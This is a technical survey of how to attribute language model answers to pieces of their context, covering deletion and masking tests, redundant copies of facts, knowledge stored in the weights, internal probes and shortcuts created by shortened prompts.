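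The reader could do without a third to a half of the marked pieces when they were removed one at a time, according to the necessity scores. Copies are only one explanation for this. Sharma and colleagues note that a linking passage may help a search tool find the answer even though a reader who already has the final passage doesn't need it. For example, a reader given only C1 would probably say "March" without knowing who owns Orlo, because C1 mentions only one month. Leaving E in every run would make the ownership sentence matter. Questions with a single marked piece automatically score 1.00 on necessity, so sets of such questions can't be compared with the others on this measure.

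Like the run on the rest of the context, the uniqueness test can miss partial redundancy, because its score falls only if the distractors supply the whole answer, alone or together. It also checks only three passages, so it may miss a reworded copy.

### Removing every copy of a fact together

Removing A1 leaves the answer intact, and so does removing A2, but removing both lowers the probability of "March" to 0.1. Yuan and colleagues use this difference to separate three questions about a fact in a document:

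- Region necessity: does the answer change after the removal of one place that states the fact?
- Fact dependence: does it change after the removal of every such place?
- Source attribution: which of these places did the model read?

For the ownership fact, the answers are no, yes and unknown. Removing {C1, C2} gives the same result for the month. Removing E, the only sentence about Halden, changes nothing. Removing whole groups therefore separates redundant facts from irrelevant ones, which the run on the rest couldn't do. Group removal alone can't show that one copy would have been enough, so both group and single removals are needed.

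#### How common copies are

Yuan and colleagues counted copies in two sets of test questions whose creators had marked the evidence. Their main count covers only strict copies, which state the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" isn't a strict copy of "33%".

The 19.5% rate given earlier is for MMLongBench-Doc, which has questions about long PDF files. In MMDocRAG, each question comes with 15 candidate passages and images chosen for relevance. In 28.1% of 196 questions, an unmarked candidate stated a required fact by itself. Including marked candidates that repeat one another, 52.0% of the questions had a fact supported by at least two candidates. A search for relevant passages naturally collects copies, so MMDocRAG is probably closer to what a model with a search component receives.

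The language model Claude did all the annotation. Two people then independently rechecked 30 questions from each benchmark, and both found copies in 2 of the 15 that Claude had labelled copy-free. Correcting for this raises the estimates to 30–33% and 34–36%, but the correction depends on just 15 questions per benchmark. The rates also vary greatly by document type. A copy existed for 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports, compared with 1 of the 24 about tutorials and workshops.

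These copies affect search scores as well as removal tests. For 46 questions whose evidence also appeared on another page, Yuan and colleagues measured how often a search system's top-ranked page contained the evidence. Counting copies as well as the marked places raised that rate by 13 to 24 percentage points, depending on the system.

#### Masking one place and masking all of them

For the removal experiment, the researchers selected 157 facts that they could locate on the page. Of these, 59 had copies, and the other 98 served as controls because their key number or phrase appeared only in the marked place. For nearly all the facts, the model received six pages, including the marked page and any page with a copy. The researchers covered the relevant lines with grey boxes or, for the one model that read only text, replaced them with a placeholder.

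The table includes only questions that a model answered correctly with nothing masked, and gives the percentage it still answered correctly after each kind of masking. "Missed dependence" is the percentage of answers that stayed correct when the marked place was masked but became wrong once every known copy was masked too.

| Model | Controls, marked place masked | With copies, marked place masked | With copies, all copies masked | Missed dependence | Number of questions with copies |
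|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.7 | 86.2 | 31.0 | 55.2 | 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.4 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 46.2 | 26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3 | 93.8 | 53.1 | 40.6 | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 11.4 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 25 |

For 41–56% of the correct answers, masking one place would wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on the fact. The single mask does correctly show that the model could do without that place. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 3.7–10.1% of answers, so loss of text in general doesn't explain the effect.

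The samples are small, so the 95% interval for missed dependence is wide, running from 22.6% to 59.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The experimenters also always included a copy, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary questions, many of which have no copy.

The masks were also imperfect. Yuan and colleagues had decided in advance to count the masking as valid for a model only if at most 20% of the controls survived, excluding questions the model could answer without the document. The two Qwen models met this criterion, but InternVL3 narrowly missed it at 20.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol failed at 28.4%. In most of the surviving controls, the fact was still visible somewhere, for instance in a picture that the text search had missed. Such unmasked copies make the estimate of missed dependence too low, because the answer survives both masks.

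The practical risk is clearest for EVICT, which masks the region a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the marked place, EVICT would withhold 86.2% of its correct answers to questions with copies, against 15.7% for the controls. But only 18% of the regions it actually cited overlapped any place that stated the fact, so the experiment can't show how often EVICT would wrongly withhold correct answers in practice.

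Tests built by masking can underrepresent redundant evidence. DocAttriBench, a benchmark for finding evidence in documents, keeps the element whose removal most disrupted the answer and leaves out ambiguous cases. It includes 68% of the comparable questions without copies but only 37% of those with copies. A method that scores well on it has therefore been tested relatively little on redundant evidence.

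#### What copies do to ablation scores

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite with the text-only model, using 128 random ablations per question. When the fact had a copy, the marked block scored about a third as high as the marked block in a control, and its average best rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The combined score of all the blocks that stated the fact was about the same as the single block's score in a control. Rankings for single questions changed considerably between runs, so only these averages are reliable.

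Adding up the scores of known copies may therefore restore the fact's importance, but not always. In the earlier comparison with one C, the surrogate's total for the ownership fact is 0.4 when one or two sentences state it, but only 0.125 when five do. Removing the copies together avoids this problem.

*The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu et al.) found that leave-one-out's top-ranked documents covered 79% of the intended answers even in pools with repeated answers, although the method gives exact copies scores of zero and so should handle repetition even less well. One reason for this coverage is that the intended answers were different facts. When only one document contains an answer that the model wrote down, deleting that document removes the answer's only source in the context, so the document scores highly. When several documents contained the same answer, only one of them had to rank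 near the top.

The other reason is that they used fixed-response scoring, which detects the small drop in probability when one of two imperfect copies is deleted. Suppose "March" has a probability of 0.90 with both A1 and A2 in the context and 0.88 with only one of them. The model writes "March" either way, so a test that compares answers scores A1 and A2 at zero, the same as E. But the log-probability falls by 0.022, which is enough to rank A1 and A2 above a distractor whose deletion has no effect.

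Yuan and colleagues counted changed answers, so most removals in their experiment seemed to have no effect. The two findings are compatible. But a small drop doesn't show how much the answer depends on the fact, because removing A1 and A2 together would lower the log-probability by 2.2, about a hundred times as much as removing either one alone.

#### Finding the copies automatically

Removing every copy requires knowing where the copies are. Missing one can leave the answer intact, and removing too much can destroy it for other reasons. Yuan and colleagues built a three-step detector.

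1. A model reads the marked place and writes down the fact it provides, along with its key numbers, names or phrases.
2. A search collects other blocks of text that contain those key strings or appear on pages similar to the fact.
3. The model looks at each block and decides whether it states the same fact by itself.

Half of the pages the detector flagged were on the annotators' list of pages with copies (a precision of 0.50), and it found just under half of the pages on that list (a recall of 0.47). A reviewer then checked the 28 flagged pages that weren't on the list and found that 10 did contain copies. Counting them raises precision to 0.68 and recall to 0.55, still below the researchers' recall target of 0.70.

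Masking the detected copies still worked fairly well. Across three models, 32–38% of answers survived, compared with 76–86% when only the marked place was masked and 20–24% when whole blocks around every annotated copy were masked. Automatic detection thus achieved about 78% of the reduction achieved by masking those blocks. The recall score covers whole documents, but the masking only had to cover copies on the six pages in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL, the detector found a copy on those pages for 21 of the 29 questions.

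Masking every block that contains a key string reduced survival further than the detector did, but it was less selective. It changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the controls, against 3.3% for the detector. The detector is therefore the better choice for testing whether an answer depends on one particular fact, even though it misses some copies.

### Supplying each piece alone

If removing two pieces together stops the model from giving its answer, either piece alone may have been enough, or the model may have needed both. Supplying each piece without the other distinguishes these cases, as long as the other necessary facts stay in the prompt. The table gives the probability of "March" for two pairs of pieces.

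| Pair | Also in every run | Neither piece | First piece only | Second piece only | Both pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | C1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A1 and C1 | nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Either A1 or A2 is enough once C1 is present, but neither A1 nor C1 is enough alone. Without C1 in the first row, all four probabilities would be 0.1, and the copies, A1 and A2, would look irrelevant. Testing a piece by itself therefore identifies copies only when the answer depends on a single fact.

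In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) applied this design to ten models that accept both text and images. They ran each model on both inputs together and then on each input alone. If only one of the single-input answers matched the joint answer, they labelled the joint answer as resting on that input. They labelled it "either" if both matched and "both" if neither did.

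The experiments used four tasks. In the first, the model names a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. The next two come from IsoBench, which presents the same mathematical problem as text and as a picture. In one, the model decides whether a function is odd, even or neither, and in the other it finds the maximum flow through a network. In the last task, GoldenView, the model answers questions about a driving scene seen by six cameras, which are divided into two sets of three.

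The models also reported what they would have answered from each input alone. In the table, the first number is the percentage of answers that got each label based on the runs, and the number in brackets is the percentage based on the models' own reports.

| Task | First input | Second input | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres (text, image) | 25.5 (48.8) | 16.9 (8.3) | 19.6 (28.6) | 38.0 (14.3) |
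| Odd or even function (text, image) | 17.9 (5.5) | 0.9 (1.8) | 80.9 (92.6) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Maximum flow (text, image) | 28.7 (6.5) | 5.8 (3.1) | 54.6 (88.3) | 10.9 (2.1) |
| Driving scene (two camera sets) | 21.6 (30.4) | 14.3 (27.2) | 59.3 (41.3) | 4.9 (1.1) |

In the network task, the text and the picture contain the same information, but the models gave the same answer from either one in only 54.6% of cases. When just one input was enough, it was more often the text. Inputs that state the same thing may therefore not be interchangeable for a model, so an experimenter who groups pieces by what they state should also check that the model can use each one.

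The driving task shows the opposite problem. The researchers divided the cameras so that only one set contained the annotated evidence for each question, but 59.3% of answers still got the label "either", which means that both runs gave the same answer. The model may have guessed, or the other cameras may have shown enough to suggest that answer. The label alone is therefore not evidence that both inputs contain the fact.

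The label "both" is also broad. On the film task, the model had to name exactly the same set of genres each time, so one extra genre in each separate answer would be enough to produce this label. This could account for some of the 38.0%.

In all four tasks, the models reported needing both inputs less often than the runs showed. The gap was largest for film genres, where they reported needing both for 14.3% of answers and the runs showed 38.0%. The reports came from a different prompt, and asking for a report can change the answer. But Javadov and colleagues found similar gaps in the open models when they used the same prompt for every run.

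### Changing one copy to a conflicting value

Deleting one copy of a fact removes a repetition, while changing it leaves the context with two conflicting statements. In the Orlo example, an experimenter could change the month in C1 to April and leave C2 unchanged. An answer of "April" would then agree with C1, and "March" would agree with C2.

A second run should reverse the edit, leaving C1 at March and changing C2 to April. The two answers are easier to interpret together than either one is alone.

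| Answer when C1 says April | Answer when C2 says April | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| April | March | the model follows C1 |
| March | April | the model follows C2 |
| March | March | it prefers March, whichever sentence says so |
| April | April | it prefers April, whichever sentence says so |

The same test works for ownership. If A1 says that Halden owns Orlo and A2 still says that Venn does, A1 leads to "June" through E, which was previously a distractor, and A2 leads to "March". The model's answer can then show which ownership sentence it followed.

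Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, instead replaced a value everywhere in the retrieved passages with a conflicting one to test whether the model was using the passages or its memory. In the Orlo example, this means changing the month to April in both C1 and C2. If the answer switches to "April", it depends on the month given in the context. This is more specific evidence than losing "March" after a deletion, which might happen because the shortened prompt confused the model.

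They also found that deletion scores predicted the result of this test poorly. Leave-one-out separated answers that followed the passages from answers that didn't with an AUC of only 0.54–0.67, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on. Abbas and colleagues suggest this happens because a deletion removes support from every possible answer at once, and remaining copies or the model's memory can then supply the original value.

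An overlooked copy of the original value is as much of a problem when editing text as it is in a removal test. In their first version, Abbas and colleagues changed the bodies of the passages but not the titles. Depending on the model, the original value was still visible in a title or in the question for 31–95% of the answers they had attributed to memory. Correcting this roughly halved the rates they had measured.

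In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported both the edited value and the one it had memorized, and said that the source seemed wrong. Between 19% and 24% of all cases were undecided because the answer contained neither value. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the original date more often when the edit was larger, in 4.6% of decided cases for shifts of 2–5 years and 16.3% for shifts of 120–200 years. A model may therefore read a passage and still reject its content.

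Changing only one copy also makes the context contradict itself. While C1 and C2 agree, the model does not have to choose between them. Once they disagree, its answer may follow the sentence that comes first, the one with more detail or the one with the more plausible month. The test therefore measures which copy the model follows in a conflict, which may not be the copy it used when the two agreed.

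### Why removal can't identify the copy that the model read

Three hypothetical models answer the Orlo question in different ways. The first uses A1 whenever it is present and A2 only if A1 is missing. The second does the reverse. The third combines the two sentences when both are present but can answer from either alone. If the prompt contains at least one C, all three models give "March" a probability of 0.9 when the prompt also contains A1, A2 or both, and 0.1 when it contains neither.

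The three models therefore agree on all 32 subsets of the context. These results determine the leave-one-out scores, surrogate weights, Shapley values, both ratios and the list of sets whose removal destroys the answer, so all of these are identical for the three models. More runs can reduce sampling noise, but they can't separate models that have the same true probability on every subset.

Deleting each copy in turn doesn't show which one the model used, even when one is clearer than the other. Suppose A2 is less clearly worded than A1, so "March" has a probability of 0.90 with A1, with or without A2, but 0.85 with A2 alone. Deleting A1 lowers the probability by 0.05, and deleting A2 has no effect. A model that uses A2 only when A1 is missing would give these probabilities, but so would one that processes A2 first and then uses A1 because A2 is unclear. The drop after deleting A1 measures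 how well A2 can replace it, which doesn't depend on which sentence the model processed first.

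## What if the model already knew the answer?

The companies in the Orlo example are made up, so a model can learn about them only from the context, but for most real questions it may also have learned the answer in training. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the context contains one sentence stating that it is Canberra and another about Australian exports. A model that already knew the answer might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 with both sentences or the first alone, and 0.95 with only the second or no context. No deletion changes the answer, so the removal test identifies no sentence as important. Every subset of the context passes the keep test, including the exports sentence alone and the empty context.

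Knowledge stored in the model's weights therefore acts like another copy of the fact that is present in every run. The experimenter can't delete this copy, so removing every copy from the context no longer separates redundant facts from irrelevant ones, the way it did in the previous section.

### Subtracting the run without context

The recovery ratio corrects for knowledge stored in the model's weights by subtracting the no-context result. It correctly gives the sentence about the capital a score of 1 and the sentence about exports a score of 0. But the gain here is only 0.02, and both ratios are unstable when the gain is small. The gain is smaller when the model already knows more of the answers.

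The table shows four hypothetical tests with 200 questions each. In every test, the kept pieces restore exactly half the gain. The last column gives the recovery ratio if four more of the runs with the kept pieces happen to produce a correct answer.

| Correct with full context | Correct with no context | Correct with kept pieces | Recovery ratio | Ratio with four more correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
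| 180 | 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 180 | 140 | 160 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 180 | 172 | 176 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 180 | 184 | 182 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the third test, four lucky answers would make the kept pieces appear to account for all of the gain from the context instead of half. In the fourth, the context made the answers slightly worse, so the ratio falls when answers based on the kept pieces improve.

Some researchers instead discard the questions that the model can answer without context, as Jain and Garimella did with HotpotQA. This avoids dividing by tiny gains, but the results then apply only to questions for which the model needs the context. If the questions are multiple choice with four options, the filter also wrongly discards about a quarter of those the model can only guess at.

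Subtraction has another problem when the answer depends on both the context and the model's knowledge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes such "complementary" cases, in which the context is enough to answer only when combined with that knowledge. Suppose Orlo were a real company, the model had learned in training that Venn owns it, and the context contained only C1. The probability of "March" would be 0.1 without C1 and 0.9 with it, so C1's recovery ratio and removal loss would both be 1. C1 would appear to be all the evidence needed, although a reader who didn't know Orlo's owner couldn't answer from it. The no-context run doesn't measure how much the model's knowledge contributes, because that knowledge doesn't make "March" more likely until C1 is present.

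The no-context run also shows only what the model can do without the context. A model that can name the capital of Australia without the context may still take the answer from a sentence in the context that gives it.

### Four ranking methods before and after fine-tuning

Trinh and colleagues controlled what the models knew by teaching them part of the material. They collected 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and gave each one a context of six passages. Three passages came from a text collection they used to fine-tune the models (train them further), and three came from a collection they left out of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

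They ranked the passages with ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM, and ran the keep and removal tests on the models as they were before fine-tuning. The ratios in the table use the share of correct answers instead of a probability. Each cell gives the results for the top one, two and three passages. The last column compares a method's rankings before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Method | Recovery ratio | Removal loss | Similarity of rankings |
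|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ContextCite | 0.38, 0.38, 0.63 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.50 | 0.42 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.46, 0.59, 0.30 | 0.06, 0.19, 0.06 | 0.43 |
| | AttriBoT | 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.38, 0.50, 0.38 | 0.36 |
| | TracLLM | 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | ContextCite | 0.53, 0.63, 0.67 | 0.21, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.39 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.49, 0.63, 0.72 | 0.19, 0.21, 0.40 | 0.42 |
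| | AttriBoT | 0.51, 0.49, 0.53 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34 |
| | TracLLM | 0.86, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.44, 0.63, 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | ContextCite | 0.57, 0.68, 0.78 | 0.07, 0.13, 0.19 | 0.56 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.62, 0.76, 0.84 | 0.05, 0.14, 0.24 | 0.46 |
| | AttriBoT | 0.56, 0.76, 0.78 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.24 | 0.47 |
| | TracLLM | 0.86, 0.94, 1.00 | 0.25, 0.32, 0.44 | 0.37 |

On both Qwen models, the recovery ratio is higher than the removal loss in every case. The clearest example is TracLLM on Qwen3-32B. Its top three passages restore the entire gain, but deleting them removes only 44% of it, so the other three preserve 56%. Both ratios already subtract the no-context accuracy, so the passages most likely repeat one another. Trinh and colleagues searched for all six using the question together with its correct answer, which would tend to find overlapping text. They compared the four methods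 with one another but not with a random choice of passages. With this much overlap, a random three of the six might also have done well.

The Llama results probably depend on very few questions. Allowing for rounding, all 18 ratios for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, as expected if the full context added only eight correct answers. A single question would then change a ratio by 0.125. This could explain why TracLLM's removal loss on Llama falls from 0.75 to 0.38 when two passages are deleted instead of one. The Qwen3-8B ratios similarly fit a gain of 43 questions, so they should be steadier.

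#### How the rankings changed

The last column of the table uses rank-biased overlap, a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and gives the most weight to the top positions. With Trinh and colleagues' settings, two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average. TracLLM, which did best on the keep and removal tests overall, scored 0.34–0.37, so its rankings before and after fine-tuning were hardly more alike than random ones.

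Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on what the model knows as well as on the context. The scores support this. After fine-tuning, they shifted lower for the three methods that use the probability of the answer, but hardly changed for TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations. Some of the change in the rankings may be noise, since ContextCite's rankings also vary between runs on the same model. Ranking the passages twice with an unchanged model would have shown how much of the difference came from fine-tuning.

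#### Telling the two kinds of passage apart

They also tested whether the scores could be used to identify passages the model had trained on. They assumed that the model already knew a relevant passage if its score was low. All four methods were right about half the time, the same as guessing, and the best result was 0.52.

However, this test gave the methods little chance of succeeding. It used only questions that the model answered correctly without context after fine-tuning but not before. The fine-tuned model needs none of the six passages to answer them, so deleting one from either collection should make little difference. The result still shows that a low score isn't a reliable sign that the model learned that particular passage in training.

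#### Measures that favour particular methods

On five other data sets, Trinh and colleagues compared the methods using the two measures from the ContextCite study. ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score in all 15 combinations of model and data set, and AttriBoT had the largest top-1 drop in 12 of them. Both results are unsurprising, because ContextCite is designed to predict the effects of random ablations, which the linear datamodeling score tests, and AttriBoT is designed to estimate the effects of single deletions, which the top-1 drop tests. Exact leave-one-out always gives the largest possible top-1 drop, so the three exceptions must come from AttriBoT's approximations or differences in how the methods were run.

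Trinh and colleagues propose a score that combines the two ratios with the similarity of the rankings, and it orders the methods differently than the older measures do. On Qwen3-8B, TokenShapley had the best new score for the top three passages, although it had the lowest linear datamodeling score in all 15 combinations. But they computed the new score only on the cybersecurity questions and the older measures only on the other data sets, so the difference in data may explain part of the disagreement.

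The main experiment has other limits. It covers one subject and one question format, and GPT-4o had rewritten the six passages into a single document with linking phrases, so deleting one passage may disrupt the text around it. Trinh and colleagues also used fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining, the original training on vast amounts of text, because the training data of these models isn't public. But facts that a model learned in three passes over a small collection may affect its answers differently from facts that appeared thousands of times, in different wording, in its pretraining data.

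### Looking for the source inside the model

If either the context or the model's memory would be enough to produce the answer, deleting parts of the context can't show which one the model used. The model's internal states might show this. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal states as input, to predict whether an answer came from the context or from memory.

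They needed training examples with a known source, so they made only one source available in each. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages, chose names that appear in them, and used three prompts to test whether a model could supply each name without the passage. They deleted the name from the passage if the model could supply it, so that the model had to recall it, and otherwise left the name in. They then recorded the model's internal states as it completed a sentence with the name. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

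On held-out examples, the better probes reached an F1 score of 0.91–0.93 using the first token of the completion, and 0.94–0.96 using the last token of the name. They also reached accuracies of 0.92 or higher on two other question sets. Performance was much worse on some unfamiliar subjects. For facts about companies and their products, the F1 score was between 0.37 and 0.63, depending on the model.

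Several controls help show what the probe detects:

- Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages, without any internal states, scored 0.65–0.68. The text alone therefore gave away some of the answers, but far from all.
- When Brink and colleagues paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the probe classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. It doesn't simply detect that a passage is present.
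- When an unrelated passage happened to contain the words of the answer, accuracy fell to 0.72 for a linear probe and 0.54 for a more complex one.
- When both the passage and the model's memory could supply the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the context.

The last result matters most here, but it is hard to interpret. In the training examples, the name appears in the passage whenever the answer comes from the context, and never when it comes from memory. A probe could therefore learn to detect that the name is in the passage, whether or not the model took it from there. The fall in accuracy with unrelated passages suggests that the probe did partly learn this. The 87.1% might mean that models usually take the answer from the passage when they can, as Brink and colleagues believe, or only that the answer was in the passage. No one knows which source the model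 used in those cases, so the probe's results can't be checked.

#### Comparing internal states with and without the document

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model processes a document differently if it saw that document in training. They ran nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with and without each document and measured how much the internal state changed in several layers. A classifier then used these changes to predict whether the document was likely to have been in the training data.

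On WikiMIA, a set of older and newer Wikipedia passages, the classifier's AUC was 0.71–0.95. Methods that use only the probability of the document's text scored 0.55–0.60. The classifier's AUC changed by at most 0.06 when Yu and colleagues matched the two groups by topic, and it varied little across four prompts. Shuffling the labels reduced it to chance. On BookMIA, a similar set made from books, the AUC was 0.84–0.97.

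These controls don't account for differences in wording between the two groups of documents. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) had already shown such differences in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. A classifier that only counted words, without using a language model, identified 94.7% of the older WikiMIA passages while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. On BookMIA it had an AUC of 0.91. Newer texts mention newer people and events, and matching by topic doesn't remove that difference. A model's internal states after reading a document reflect the document's words, so the classifier that uses those states may be detecting the document's age instead of the model's familiarity with it.

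Other details add to the doubt. Yu and colleagues date the newer passages to after February 2018, but models released in 2024 may well have trained on later Wikipedia pages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC on WikiMIA is 0.778 in their main results and 0.957 in later comparisons. On a third data set, MIMIR, the method performed no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of documents coming from different collections, but that difference should make the groups easier to separate.

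Even a perfect version of this method wouldn't identify the source of an answer. A model that saw a document in training could answer from memory, but it may still use the copy in its context. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a first step that can't certify individual answers.

#### What a model's report of its source depends on

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four open models where their answers came from. They gave each model a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is, and told it to use the document if relevant. The models answered "Paris" whether the document stated this or was about something else. The models reported the document as their source in the first case and their own knowledge in the second, although they could answer without the document in both.

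After a model had finished its answer, Afendulev and colleagues deleted or replaced the results it had stored while processing the document. This never changed the model's report. They then copied in the stored results for the question and answer from another run, where the question and answer had the same words but the document was different, and the report always matched that other run. The models' reports therefore depended on internal states from the time of answering rather than on rereading the document afterwards.

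These states could record that the document contained the answer or that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues leave this open, and the probe has the same ambiguity. One of their results suggests that the states are connected with the model's use of the document. They calculated the average difference between the internal states in runs with supporting documents and in runs with irrelevant ones. Adding or subtracting this difference while two of the models were answering switched the source of the answer in 51–85% of cases, even when the instructions favoured the other source. Random changes of the same size did so in at most 4.1% of cases in three of the four conditions and 24% in the fourth.

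### Should a fact the model didn't need get credit?

If a passage supports the answer but the model would have given the same answer without it, Cohen-Wang and colleagues would give the passage a low score. They think an attribution method should point to no source when a statement comes from the model's training and doesn't rely on the context. They acknowledge that users may find this unintuitive, but the low score correctly predicts that deleting the passage won't change the answer. Users can also take it as a warning that the answer may come from training data, which could be out of date.

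Trinh and colleagues would give a high score to a passage that states what the model already knows, because they are interested in the knowledge it contains as well as the effect of its text. In their example, the passage correctly states that a programming command works in version 1 of a software library. If it scored low, a system that discards low-scoring passages would remove the evidence a user needs to check the answer. For the same reason, they consider it a fault when fine-tuning changes a passage's rank. Under Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition, the score should change, because the model no longer needs the passage.

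The disagreement resembles the one about overdetermined causes, and Mackie's idea of a causal field helps to explain it. If everything the model learned in training belongs to the background, the empty context is sufficient for the answer. No passage is then a necessary part of a sufficient set, so none is a cause under the NESS test. If the learned fact counts as one more condition alongside the passages, it is related to the supporting passage as A2 is to A1, and the passage is a cause. Testing the model from before fine-tuning applies the second view, since that model lacks facts learned in fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, there is usually no earlier model to test.

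Whether the model needed a passage also depends on what would have replaced it. When a document in Afendulev and colleagues' tests falsely stated that the capital of France is Tokyo, the models answered "Tokyo", and they followed such false documents in at least 92% of runs. Deleting a true sentence naming Paris as the capital would leave the answer unchanged, so its deletion score would be close to zero. But replacing it with the false one would put the error in the answer, which anyone maintaining the documents would want to know.

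## Does a model behave normally on a context with pieces missing?

A keep test removes evidence, but it also gives the model an unusual prompt, perhaps one sentence instead of fifty. Researchers call such prompts out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the model's training data. The model may produce the same answer through a shortcut that only the shortened prompt allows. It may also produce a different answer because of the gaps, even though the kept pieces contain everything it needs.

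### How deleting a distractor creates a shortcut

So far, we have assumed in the Orlo example that "March" has a probability of 0.1 unless the prompt names Orlo's owner. But a real model given only C1 might output "March" anyway, because the prompt contains no other month. Suppose that, without an ownership sentence, "March" has a probability of 0.85 when it is the only month in the prompt and 0.45 when E adds June.

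| Pieces in the prompt | Probability of "March" | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| C1, E | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| A1, C1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A1, C1, E | 0.9 | 1 |

C1 now nearly passes as sufficient on its own, although a reader couldn't derive the answer from it. Searches for small sets are especially likely to accept a set like this. E can only lower the probability of "March", so it has the lowest Shapley value, and a search that deletes the lowest-scoring pieces first starts with E. With a threshold of 0.8, greedy deletion can then drop both ownership sentences and return a single C. If it tries deleting E last, it returns one A and one C.

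The same shortcut is common in HotpotQA, the source of many of the results described earlier. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. Answering it should require a paragraph about the reserve and another about the bonobo, but only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader doesn't need the one about the reserve. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, examined 100 questions that link two paragraphs in this way. A single paragraph was enough for 35 of them because the distractor paragraphs were too weak. In most of those 35, the distractors didn't include another thing of the right type.

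In a separate test with 200 such questions, people who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.37 on F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. Another group saw the eight distractors but only one of the two necessary paragraphs, and still scored 82.06. A keep test usually removes most or all of the distractors, which should make shortcuts more common.

Better distractors help somewhat. Min and colleagues' model read each paragraph separately, so it couldn't combine facts from different paragraphs, but it still scored 67.08. When they chose distractors that were likely to fool it and matched the type of the necessary paragraphs, its score fell to 40.73. After training on distractors chosen to fool it, it recovered to 58.42, so it had probably learned other shortcuts.

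Deleting competing text can also help a model that already has all the evidence. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and asked five small open models for the code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97–1.00 when no other sentence gave a code for the river and 0.25–0.52 when at least one did. Codes for other things had little effect. Even a careful reader could only guess between two codes for the same river, so these errors don't necessarily mean the models were confused. But a keep test that deletes a contradiction can make the kept pieces look better than the full context. In the Orlo example, E is like a code for something else while the prompt names Orlo's owner, but it becomes a rival once the ownership sentences are deleted.

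### Answers that survive on one or two words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that models predating today's language models could answer from almost nothing. They repeatedly deleted the least important word of an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model, given a paragraph about Tesla, correctly answered what he had spent Astor's money on. It gave the same answer when the question was cut to the word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks, the shortened inputs averaged 1.5 to 2.3 words. People's F1 score on the reading questions fell from 80.58 with the full questions to 31.72 with the shortened ones.

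Feng and colleagues shortened the question and left the paragraph intact, while most keep tests do the reverse. Both kinds of test can reveal a model that picks out a plausible phrase without checking that it answers the question. One of their questions asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph described the practice sites of two teams. The procedure deleted "Broncos" first. Without that word, a reader could not tell which team the question meant, but the model still gave the right place with a confidence of about 0.9.

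The model gave the same answer after these deletions, so the remaining words were sufficient in the behavioural sense, but it does not follow that they explain how the model answers the full question. Feng and colleagues partly corrected the behaviour by training the models to be uncertain about shortened inputs. After this training, the average shortened reading-comprehension question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and accuracy on normal questions hardly changed.

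### Lost information or an unfamiliar input?

An image experiment from the same year shows the opposite error, where an unfamiliar input makes the deleted parts look more important than they are. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a uniform colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new classifiers on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

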